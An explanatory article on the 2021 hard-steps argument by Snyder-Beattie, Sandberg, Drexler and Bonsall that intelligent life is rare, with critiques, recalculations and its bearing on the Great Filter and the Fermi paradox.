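# Michael Bonsall and the rarity of intelligent life: what it implies for the Great Filter and the long-term future

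## The 2021 argument that intelligent life is rare

Earth is the only planet known to have life, and one case is a poor guide to how often life or intelligence arises. Estimates of the chance that a suitable planet produces a civilization range from near certainty to so low that fewer than one civilization would be expected in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach Earth. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall, all then at Oxford, used the dates of major evolutionary steps on Earth to address this question. They concluded that intelligent life is exceptionally rare and that humanity may be the only civilization in the observable universe.

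If intelligence hardly ever evolves, that would resolve the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the expectation of many alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gave that name to whatever makes it extremely improbable that lifeless matter gives rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. If the filter lies in humanity's evolutionary past, it is not an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For longtermists, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority, extinction may look worse if no other civilization exists to fill the space that humans would have left empty.

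### Michael Bonsall

Bonsall is Professor of Mathematical Biology at Oxford. According to St Peter's College's page *Professor Michael Bonsall*, he took his first degree and doctorate at Imperial College London and held a Royal Society fellowship there. Most of his research concerns the dynamics of animal populations, and his policy work has mainly concerned genetically modified organisms. According to the University of Oxford's page, also titled *Professor Michael Bonsall*, he served for nine years on a government committee on their release and advised a House of Lords inquiry into modified insects. Extinction and alien life are a sideline. His group's page *Existential Risk, Biosecurity And Biotechnology* describes a collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford centre that studied long-term risks. One strand of the collaboration concerns the bias that arises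 because people can only observe a past consistent with their own existence.

Bonsall's fullest public remarks on the subject are in Sarah Whitebloom's *It's Biology's time now*, a university profile that also ran in shorter form as *Time for Biology* (2022). He told her that life on Earth went through a series of hard steps, that "we have only seen that once", and that complex life is therefore probably rare. Finding it on another planet "would change the equation". Asked about dangers, he talked about engineered and natural pathogens and the case for stronger biosecurity: "If I were going to push anything, that would be it." AI came up once, as a method that biologists should learn, and he seems to have made no public statement about it in 2025 or 2026. In the profile he drew no conclusions about the Great Filter or the long-term future, though other people have.

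### Carter's coincidence

The 2021 argument builds on the work of the physicist Brandon Carter. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), Carter compared the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilization, about 4 billion years, with the time the Sun spends steadily burning hydrogen, about 10 billion years. These durations agree to within a factor of two or three, although the complexity of living things, which makes evolution slow, has no obvious connection to the weakness of gravity, which makes stars burn slowly.

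Carter asked how long evolution takes, on average, to produce a civilization on planets like Earth. The average could be much shorter than a star's lifetime, much longer, or about the same. Carter set aside the last possibility unless the evidence required it, because it would be a coincidence without a cause. If the average were much shorter, humans should have appeared early in the Sun's life, and it is hard to think what would have delayed them for billions of years. Carter concluded that the average is much longer than the Sun's lifetime. If so, most suitable planets lose their star before a civilization evolves, and civilizations are "exceedingly rare" even if suitable planets are common.

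Yet it did happen here in time, which seems puzzling. Carter explains this as an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only see histories that produced observers. He compared it to a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. Catching a mouse in a mousetrap doesn't show which animal does most of the damage, because the trap could not have held a rat. Similarly, observers can look back over their planet's history only if they arose before time ran out. On most planets where that happened, they will have arisen late in the available time, because arising in the first tenth of it would have needed much more luck.

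Carter's argument assumes that unrelated timescales rarely coincide. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tried to measure how rarely, by comparing the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with unrelated durations. About 0.5% of the half-lives were close to the 230 million years that the Sun takes to circle the galaxy, and the average over three such comparisons was 2.6%. This supports Carter only by analogy. Few half-lives fall near any given duration because they span an enormous range, and Carter's argument works only if evolution's typical duration was just as uncertain beforehand.

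Carter also tried to estimate the number of improbable steps. Suppose that a civilization requires *n* hard steps, meaning evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is far longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of having completed all of them by time *t* then grows as *t* to the power *n*, so the last step tends to come late, and later when there are more steps. If all the steps are completed within a habitable window of length *L*, the habitable time left afterward averages *L*/(*n* + 1). In 1983 Earth seemed to have several billion habitable years left, which pointed to one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced that figure to about a billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recount that the estimated number of steps rose as a result, with the Earth scientist Andrew Watson finding a best fit at four and Carter suggesting five or six in 2008.

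*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) again raised the estimate of how long Earth may remain habitable. It modelled how rock weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air as the Sun brightens, and found that land plants might last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. With 4.2 billion years already elapsed, Carter's formula then gives between two and three hard steps, compared with about four if only one billion years remain.

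Hanson's essay has the clearest illustration of how looking only at successes changes the evidence. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks, in order, by trial and error. The locks have from one to five dials with ten numbers each, so the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. About one attempt in ten thousand opens all five. In those successful attempts, the locks take an average of 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with another 0.24 hours left at the end. Someone who saw only these attempts could identify the two easy locks, which take about their normal time, but could not tell the ten-hour lock from the hundred-hour one.

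### The 2021 model

Earlier work building on Carter's assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the list of steps and estimated how hard each one was. To do this, they estimated the expected transition time, β, which is the average time a transition would take across many similar planets.

In the model the transitions happen in a fixed order, and each becomes possible only once the one before it has occurred. From then on it has the same chance of happening in any given million years. The wait *t* for a transition therefore follows an exponential distribution, with density (1/β)e^(−t/β), and multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of a whole history with waits t₁ to tₙ:

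(1/β₁)e^(−t₁/β₁) × … × (1/βₙ)e^(−tₙ/βₙ)

Next comes the correction for the selection effect. Let F(L) be the probability that all *n* waits together fit inside the habitable window *L*. Only planets where they fit have anyone to study the fossil record, so the authors divided the likelihood by F(L). The result is the probability of Earth's particular history among planets that succeeded. (The division treats humanity's existence as no evidence about how common intelligence is. The self-indication assumption, under which one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like oneself they predict, would cancel it.)

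Now let every β grow far beyond *L*. Each factor e^(−t/β) approaches 1, and the likelihood flattens out to 1/(β₁β₂…βₙ), whatever the individual waits were. F(L) is this same flat density added up over every set of waits whose total is at most *L*. For one step, that set is a line of length L. For two it is a triangle of area L²/2, for three a pyramid of volume L³/6, and in general its size is Lⁿ/n!. So F(L) approaches Lⁿ/(n! β₁β₂…βₙ), the βs cancel in the division, and the adjusted likelihood settles at

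n!/Lⁿ

which is above zero and contains no β at all. However improbable the steps become, the fit to Earth's history gets no worse. The flatness of the density also explains Hanson's locks: since it does not depend on how the time was divided up, all the hard steps share the hour equally on average.

As an illustration, suppose that intelligence needed one transition, which took 4.2 billion years in a window of 5.2 billion.

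| Expected transition time (billion years) | Chance of finishing within the window | Likelihood before correction | Likelihood after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 4.2 | 71% | 0.088 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.000001 | 0.19 |

Without the correction, the likelihood of an expected time of 4.2 billion years is almost ninety times that of 1,000 billion. With the correction, 1,000 billion has a slightly higher likelihood, and the data don't distinguish it from a million billion or any longer time. An expected time of 1 billion years has about one-thirteenth the adjusted likelihood of these long times, and at half a billion the adjusted likelihood drops below 0.0005. So the data rule out fast steps but put no upper limit on the expected time of slow ones.

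An early transition would be only weak evidence against extreme slowness. If the single transition had taken 1 billion of the 5.2 billion years, the best-fitting expected time would be about 1 billion years, with an adjusted likelihood of 0.37. The adjusted likelihood at the slow end would stay at 0.19, giving a ratio of about two to one.

The constant rate is the model's crudest assumption, as the authors acknowledge. They chose it because it requires the least biological detail. Two of them, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, relaxed a related assumption in a 2022 follow-up, *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by letting catastrophes undo a transition that had already happened.

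### Dates, prior and results

Bonsall and his co-authors considered four transitions: the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. Human intelligence required all four, and biologists disagree widely about how likely each was. They left out multicellular life because it seems to have arisen more than forty times, so it cannot be very unlikely.

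For the main calculations, the window opens 4.2 billion years ago, around the time the oceans formed. Life appears 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion and intelligence at the present day. The window closes a billion years from now, near the middle of a range of 0.8 to 1.3 billion, when the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable for complex life. (Bonsall told Whitebloom that we are "four fifths of the way through the lifetime of the sun". That fraction fits this window, but the Sun is only about halfway through its own lifetime.) The steps therefore took 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years, and 1.0 billion years remain. If all four steps were hard, the expected length of each of these five intervals would be 1.04 billion years. The actual intervals must average 1.04 because they add up to 5.2, so the average isn't evidence that the steps were hard, but none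 of the intervals is short or long enough to look out of place.

Converting likelihoods to probabilities also requires a prior, the probabilities given to hypotheses before considering the evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude within a stated range the same probability. An expected time between 1 and 10 billion years therefore starts out as probable as one between 1,000 and 10,000 billion. An advantage of this prior is that it is the same whether expressed in waiting times or in rates. A prior spread evenly over waiting times would put nine tenths of the probability in the slowest order of magnitude, while one spread evenly over rates would concentrate it at the fast end.

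A log-uniform prior needs limits. The lower one is 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, a few minutes, which is roughly how long fast-growing bacteria take to double. The upper one, 10¹⁰ billion years, has much less evidence behind it. In support, the paper cites processes that depend on hitting a rare combination. A protein chain of 300 units, for example, has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes, and a blind search through them would take many times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold in seconds because evolution has selected sequences that do, but there was no evolution before life began. This shows that immense waiting times are conceivable, but not that each order of magnitude up to 10¹⁰ billion years deserves the same weight as the ones below.

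These limits span 24 orders of magnitude, nearly 15 of them below the length of Earth's habitable window, so the prior leans towards fast steps. The dates rule out most of those fast steps and shift the probability to the slow end, where the likelihood is flat. The table gives the published prior and posterior probabilities (before and after taking the evidence into account) for three levels of optimism about a planet like Earth.

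| Steps counted | Chance of intelligence above 1% | Above 1 in 10¹² | Above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two: life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| Three: also eukaryotes | 27% → 0.22% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| Four: also sex | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

The thresholds correspond very roughly to the number of stars in the galaxy, 10¹², and in the observable universe, 10²⁴. With four steps, the weight on a better than 1% chance falls from 18% to 0.03%, and the weight on a chance above 1 in 10²⁴ falls from 71% to 11%. These four-step figures are the basis for the suggestion that humanity is alone in the observable universe. With only two steps the last figure is still 68%, so even on the published numbers the suggestion depends on how many steps one counts. The dates matter less than the number of steps. Moving the origin of life back to 4.2 billion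 years ago and the origin of sex to 1.7 billion, in a window of 5.8 billion years, raises the four-step figures to 0.27% and 26%.

However, the right-hand column cannot be correct as printed. If two steps both have the slowest expected time that the prior allows, 10¹⁰ billion years, the chance that both finish within the window is 5.2²/(2 × 10²⁰), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, far higher than 1 in 10²⁴. Every combination that the prior allows exceeds the threshold, so the weight should be 100% before and after the update, but the paper gives 94% and 68%. All nine prior weights are right to within a percentage point or two if the thresholds are really e⁻², e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁴ (about 14%, 6 in a million and 4 in 100 billion). The most likely cause seems to be a mix-up between natural logarithms and powers of ten.

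The slip matters a good deal for the claim about the observable universe. Using the paper's stated prior and thresholds, an approximate recalculation puts the weight on a chance above 1 in 10²⁴ at roughly 80 to 85% with four steps, rather than 11%. The recalculation still supports the more modest claim that expected transition times probably exceed Earth's lifetime by a wide margin, since the weight on a better than 1% chance stays under 10% with two steps and under 1% with four. But making it likely that humanity is alone in the observable universe would require either more hard steps or a prior that extends well past 10¹⁰ billion years.

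## Whether the argument for rarity holds

### How slow a transition could be

Both slow and extremely slow transitions are consistent with the dates on Earth, so the result depends heavily on the prior's upper limit of 10¹⁰ billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted that any limit would be controversial, so they calculated how low it would have to be for intelligence to look reasonably likely on a planet like Earth. The table gives the published limits in billions of years.

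| Steps counted | 10% of posterior on a chance above 1% | 10% on a chance above 10% | 50% on a chance above 1% | 50% on a chance above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 63,000 | 1,300 | 63 | 16 |
| Three | 250 | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| Four | 63 | 16 | 10 | 4 |

With three steps, assigning even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than 10% chance of evolving requires ruling out expected transition times above 40 billion years. Bonsall and his coauthors consider such limits unrealistically low. However, the thresholds seem to be affected by the same slip as before, and to be e⁻² and e⁻¹ (about 14% and 37%) rather than 1% and 10%. For a true 10% threshold, an approximate recalculation raises the 40-billion-year limit to roughly 500 billion years and the 6-billion-year limit to about 30 billion. This is less demanding, but the 500-billion-year limit still requires confidence that no transition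 is expected to take more than about a hundred times Earth's habitable lifetime.

The case against such confidence is that a transition may need one particular combination of many elements. If there are *N* elements, each of which can be in either of two states, the transition's rate falls as 2⁻ᴺ, so 33 extra elements make it almost ten billion times slower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that the origin of eukaryotes may have needed such a combination. Mitochondria, which power eukaryotic cells, descend from bacteria that ended up living inside another cell, but swallowing a bacterium takes machinery that only eukaryotes have. The host lineage then had to evolve defences against stray bacterial DNA before the damage drove it extinct. Language might likewise have needed a specific set of genetic variants that were useless separately.

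The combinatorial argument assumes a blind search. But natural selection can build a complex trait gradually when the intermediate stages are useful, as it did with the eye. The authors acknowledge that some researchers think language evolved this way. The argument is therefore strongest for the origin of life, which had no natural selection to guide it, and weaker for intelligence.

The choice of prior has caused problems in earlier work on how easily life starts. According to Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, a 2002 analysis found strong evidence that life starts easily, but mostly because its prior unintentionally favoured that answer. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that under plausible uninformative priors, life's early start is consistent with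 an arbitrarily low probability of life. Better dates alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, but biological evidence might. In the 2021 paper, Bonsall and his co-authors predict that rare chance events will turn out to be necessary to explain puzzles such as how error correction evolved without error correction already in place. They accept that finding relatively easy pathways would falsify this.

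Another objection is that the calculation assumes intelligence elsewhere needs transitions like Earth's. Evolution has no obvious tendency towards humans, and most of the tree of life never went through the later transitions on the list. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that only one of about 50 billion species had evolved human intelligence, and the astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many unlikely routes could together make intelligence likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who recount this debate, answer that if much easier routes existed, humans should expect to have evolved by one of them. Their answer works only if humans are typical of intelligent observers. If Mayr was right, intelligence may be even rarer than the model suggests, so his objection weakens the calculation more than the conclusion that intelligence is rare.

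### Whether the environment set the pace

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that unsuitable conditions on Earth could have delayed humans for billions of years. Carter found it hard to think of anything that could have caused such a delay, but they argue that Earth scientists can easily do so. Their main example is a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, or the last 9% of Earth's history. Eukaryotes needed at most 0.4% of the present level, but there probably wasn't even that much until about 2.2 billion years ago. The oldest eukaryote-like fossils are about 1.65 billion years old, so counting from when there was enough oxygen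 shortens the wait for eukaryotes from about 2 billion years to perhaps half a billion.

Mills and colleagues also question whether transitions that seem to have happened only once really did. Other lineages may have made the same transitions and then died out. One group of amoebae acquired its own photosynthetic compartments 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three species in this group, and if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, its fossils would almost certainly not show that it had these compartments. Alternatively, the first lineage to make a transition may have prevented others from making it, either by taking all the available space or by destroying the conditions that made the transition possible. For example, life probably began without oxygen, which photosynthesis later added to the air.

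So uniqueness is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks. But the transitions may still be hard, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely within Earth's lifetime. If it wasn't, there are still hard steps, but some of them are geological. And if oxygen typically takes billions of years to build up, for reasons unconnected with the lifetime of stars, Carter's coincidence remains, now as a match between the time oxygen takes and the lifetime of stars. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen might rise much faster on other planets, but nobody knows whether Earth was fast, slow or typical.

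Their paper counts sexual reproduction as part of the origin of eukaryotes, because the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had sex. That would leave the 2021 calculation with three steps instead of four, and raise the published probability that the chance is above 1 in 10²⁴ from 11% to 30%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen hypothesis. They assumed that vertebrates could not colonise land until oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had colonised land, 340 million years ago. This made fast rates more probable, but over 60% of the probability stayed on chances below 1 in 10¹². The logarithm error may have affected this figure too, since a rough recalculation for two transitions gives about a quarter. Very slow rates still remain plausible, because two hard steps could easily produce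 waits of 0.46 and 0.34 billion years with a billion years left over.

Andrew Watson, whose earlier work had favoured four hard steps, has since tried to combine the two views. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, treats the slow environmental changes as consequences of hard steps. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis, for example, evolved about half a billion years before oxygen accumulated in the air. If the next step is impossible during such delays, and they add up to Δ, then the last of *n* hard steps in a habitable lifetime *L* happens on average at

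(*nL* + Δ)/(*n* + 1)

With a lifetime of 5.7 billion years, humans arriving 80% of the way through it and delays of 1.5 billion years, *n* is about 2.7. Without the delays, it would be 4. Watson's candidates are photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans. He leaves out the origin of life because he sees no compelling evidence that it was unlikely.

Astronomers may be able to decide between these views using telescopes. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly find none. Because oxygen can build up without life, he recommends looking for methane alongside it. Finding both gases would be strong evidence against Watson's version of the model but weaker evidence against the 2021 version, which does not count photosynthesis as a step. It would suggest that life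 starts easily, but leave open how hard it is for eukaryotes and intelligence to evolve.

### Catastrophes

Another possible cause of delay is repeated disaster. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled this with a Markov chain, a process whose next move depends only on its current state. The state is the number of transitions completed so far. Evolution moves the chain forward, and catastrophes send it back. To allow for the observation selection effect, they considered only histories that reach intelligence within the habitable lifetime *L*. In those histories, the probability of having completed exactly *i* of the *n* transitions at time *t* is

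p₀ᵢ(t) × pᵢₙ(L − t) / p₀ₙ(L)

where pᵢⱼ(t) is the probability of going from *i* transitions to *j* in time *t*.

In one version there were six hard steps, each expected to take a thousand times the planet's habitable lifetime, and a catastrophe could wipe out life until it had completed the third. When catastrophes were frequent, the first two steps happened at almost the same time as the third. Life that stayed vulnerable for long was usually destroyed, so most histories that led to observers got through that stage quickly, even though catastrophes made the steps no easier. A step that happened fast on Earth may therefore have been hard, and earlier estimates of the number of hard steps may be too low.

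They then asked whether catastrophes could replace hard steps altogether. In this version, each of five transitions took about a tenth of the habitable lifetime, so intelligence would have had a 97% chance of evolving in time without catastrophes. Galaxy-wide catastrophes such as gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from exploding or merging stars) delayed it until they became rarer.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall reject this as the whole explanation for two reasons. First, gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, so they can't easily explain why eukaryotes, which evolved in the oceans, took over a billion years to appear. Second, arrival times in the model varied so much that some civilizations should have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years, yet there is no sign of them. The fossil record doesn't support the explanation either, since it contains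 no series of land vertebrates evolving large brains and being wiped out, although animals have been big enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. The first reason seems stronger, because the second relies on the same lack of visible civilizations that rarity is supposed to explain.

### Whether our existence is evidence

The selection correction treats human existence as uninformative about how common civilizations are, but under the self-indication assumption (SIA), human existence is evidence that they are common. If one hypothesis predicts ten human-like civilizations and another predicts ten billion, SIA makes the second a billion times more likely than the first, other things being equal.

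The effect is easiest to see with a single transition that took 4.2 billion years. The 2021 model divides the likelihood, (1/β)e^(−4.2/β), by the chance of finishing within the habitable window. SIA multiplies it by the same chance, because if planets succeed twice as often, there are twice as many civilizations. The two operations cancel, which leaves the original likelihood, and that is highest when the expected time β is 4.2 billion years. With a log-uniform prior over a very wide range, the posterior probability that the expected time exceeds any value *B*, in billions of years, is

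1 − e^(−4.2/*B*)

For a trillion years this is 0.4%. The median is about 6 billion years, and at that rate more than half of Earth-like planets would produce intelligence in time.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that SIA, if correct, "could greatly undermine" their argument. They don't adopt it, because it would also make it practically certain that the universe is huge or infinite, before anyone had looked at the astronomical evidence. It would also give substantial probability to a bizarre theory on which every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes", only because there would be so many observers if it were true. They add that SIA is still poorly understood.

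Brewer and colleagues reject SIA-like reasoning for a similar reason. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and starts with a log-uniform prior for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. If she weights hypotheses by how likely they make her own existence, she becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in a thousand, without having seen a single planet. Their alternative also takes into account that she could have been any of the observers who exist. A universe with *M* observers gives *M* times as many opportunities for someone exactly like Alice, but only a 1/*M* chance that she is the observer in question. The numbers cancel, and all that remains is the probability that anyone exists at all:

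1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

*p* is the chance that a suitable planet produces observers, and *N* is the number of suitable planets in the whole universe. The existence of observers counts against a hypothesis only if *p* is well below 1/*N*. The whole universe may be far larger than the observable part, so humanity could still be alone in everything telescopes can reach.

These arguments against SIA rest on its implausible consequences, which a convinced defender can accept. Observations are unlikely to settle this dispute, unlike the one over oxygen. The 2021 result therefore depends on rejecting SIA, and its authors give reasons for doing so but no proof.

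### Early life, Mars and red dwarfs

Recent evidence has strengthened the case that life starts easily. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, the astronomer David Kipping (2025) compared the hypothesis that life typically arises quickly on a planet like Earth with the hypothesis that it typically takes much longer than the planet lasts. Suppose the first evidence of life dates from a time *t* after the oceans formed, in a habitable window of length *T*. If both life and intelligence were hard steps, the chance of life appearing by time *t* would be about 2*t*/*T*. If life arises quickly, that chance is close to 1. The odds in favour of a quick start are therefore about *T*/(2*t*), and Kipping shows that they are at least this high however quickly or slowly intelligence evolves.

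His earlier paper, *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), put these odds at 3 to 1 or better using fossils about 3.7 billion years old, and at about 9 to 1 using disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago. The new figure of 13 to 1 relies on a genetic study that dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, about 200 million years after the oceans formed.

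Kipping warns that the date may be wrong, and that Earth-like conditions may be rare even if life arises quickly wherever they exist. Under the catastrophe model, even a hard first step could have happened early if early life was fragile, and Kipping's formula does not allow for this. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that life could be rare despite its early start. Odds of 13 to 1 should still move most people towards thinking that life starts easily, but would not convince someone who began with strong reasons to doubt it.

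They bear much less on intelligence. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues dropped the origin of life and kept only eukaryotes and intelligence, the published probability that the chance exceeded 1% was 1.2%. Correcting the logarithm slip would raise this to only a few percent. Their conclusion is compatible with microbes being common throughout the galaxy.

Mars could provide a second example of life. In September 2025 NASA announced that a sample its Perseverance rover took from a rock called Cheyava Falls contained a potential biosignature, a feature that life might have produced. *In September 2025, NASA announced that a Perseverance sample* (Space Daily, 2026) stresses that this was not a detection of life. Large, complex carbon molecules were confirmed in the Bright Angel formation in June 2026 (Thompson, 2026, *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*). The rover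 had detected organic material hundreds of times in two mudstones there (Gohd, 2026, *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*). But ordinary chemistry could also have made the molecules, and *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) reports that only samples brought back to Earth can settle how they formed.

Even confirmed life on Mars might not count as a second origin, because rocks have travelled between Mars and Earth, and the 2021 paper predicts that any Martian life would share an ancestor with life on Earth. Spiegel and Turner point out that an independent origin would be much stronger evidence than any date for the first life on Earth, because the chance of life starting twice falls towards zero as the expected time for it to start grows. An independent origin would therefore be evidence against very long expected times for the origin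 of life, but not for any later step.

The 2021 model also predicts that nearly all intelligent life should be found around red dwarfs, small stars that can last about a trillion years. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so a window 200 times as long as Earth's would make success 40,000 times as likely with two steps and over a billion times as likely with four. But humans orbit a yellow star. Assuming that humans are typical, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes red-dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. The cause might be stellar flares, or that one side of the planet always faces the star.

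Brewer and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from the same fact. They find that humanity's position counts against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of all observers, but red dwarfs and yellow stars could still host comparable numbers. Humanity's position might also mean only that civilizations around yellow stars have larger populations, and most life around red dwarfs could be in the future.

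Telescopes can test the prediction by checking whether rocky planets around red dwarfs have kept atmospheres that could support complex life. Barren planets would only weakly support the model, because flares could strip their atmospheres whether or not intelligence requires hard steps. Finding that many of these planets are as hospitable as Earth would be much more informative, because the model could no longer explain why humans do not live around a red dwarf.

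## Whether a silent universe is a warning about human survival

### Why easy past steps would be bad news

The silence of space needs no further explanation if intelligence is rare, but if intelligence is common, something stops civilizations from becoming visible and may soon stop ours. Hanson set out this worry in nine stages: a suitable star system, reproducing molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and an expansion that fills the visible universe. As far as anyone can see, nothing has reached the ninth stage, so at least one of the transitions must be extremely improbable. The easier the past transitions were, "the bleaker our future chances probably are".

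Hanson's argument requires only that a few members of a civilization want to expand, because those who spread come to outnumber those who stay at home, and a million years is short in the life of a galaxy. He also reached the unusual conclusion that finding an alien radio signal would be bad news, while finding none is mildly good news.

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same reasoning to Mars. If life had arisen independently on two planets of one solar system, it would probably have arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the main obstacle. Fossil bacteria would rule out only that early step, but vertebrate-like fossils would rule out nearly every step before intelligence, which Bostrom thought would be the worst news ever printed. He therefore hoped Mars was sterile.

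Bostrom assumes that the observable universe contains about 10²² stars. Let *p* be the chance that a given star produces a civilization like ours, and *q* the chance that such a civilization becomes visible across space. Since we see no others, 10²² × *p* × *q* is probably not much above 1. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰, a trillion civilizations have reached our stage, and *q* must be about 10⁻¹² or less. If *p* is 10⁻²⁴, the expected number of civilizations is 0.01, and silence gives no information about *q*.

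Even a small share of the Filter would be alarming if it lay ahead. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, pointed out that if the Filter is 20 orders of magnitude and a tenth of them are still to come, humanity has a less than 1% chance of expanding into space. His 1998 essay has a similar figure, 1%. He thought that most of the Filter was probably biological, but as an illustration he divided it evenly among eleven steps, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance or the equivalent. One step was humanity avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonisation. The 1% is therefore not an estimate from evidence about human survival.

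A low *q* need not mean extinction, either. Interstellar travel may be much harder than it looks, and civilizations could last for a long time at home. But if the obstacle is a catastrophe, it has to stop almost every civilization. Bostrom argues that asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them, and that a collapse lasting a thousand years would only delay the survivors. A more plausible candidate is a technology that nearly every civilization discovers and that destroys almost all of those that do.

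### Uncertainty about the origin of life

The warning starts from the expectation that the universe is full of civilizations. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this expectation comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were known values. Sandberg and Drexler later co-wrote the 2021 paper with Bonsall.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example of how point estimates can understate the chance of an empty galaxy. The chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty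 21% of the time. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but most of that average comes from a minority of draws that produce crowded galaxies. In half of the draws, the expected number is below about nine.

For the real calculation they used the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. They gave six of them log-uniform distributions:

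| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of living planets that develop intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of civilizations that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The seventh factor is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. They assumed a median of one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much suitable material there was or how rare the right chemical combination is. Small differences in the size of the required molecules also change the waiting time enormously.

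The resulting average for *N* is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The paper gives a 52% chance that *N* is below 1, which it treats as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, and a 38% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. A second method, which draws each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates instead of relying on the authors' own judgement, puts these chances at 30% and 10%.

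The 38% depends heavily on the spread of 50 orders of magnitude. In an approximate recalculation with a spread of 10 orders and everything else unchanged, it falls to about 10%, while the chance of being alone in the galaxy falls only to about 41%. The authors consider their spread conservative because they think uncertainty about the rate could cover 200 orders of magnitude or more. Their main support for such numbers is a protein calculation, also used in the 2021 paper, that shows only that such slow chemistry is conceivable.

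Sandberg and colleagues then updated these probabilities on the silence itself. The result depends on which observation one uses.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median chance of life on a habitable planet | Median detectable lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
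| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No settlers have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 |

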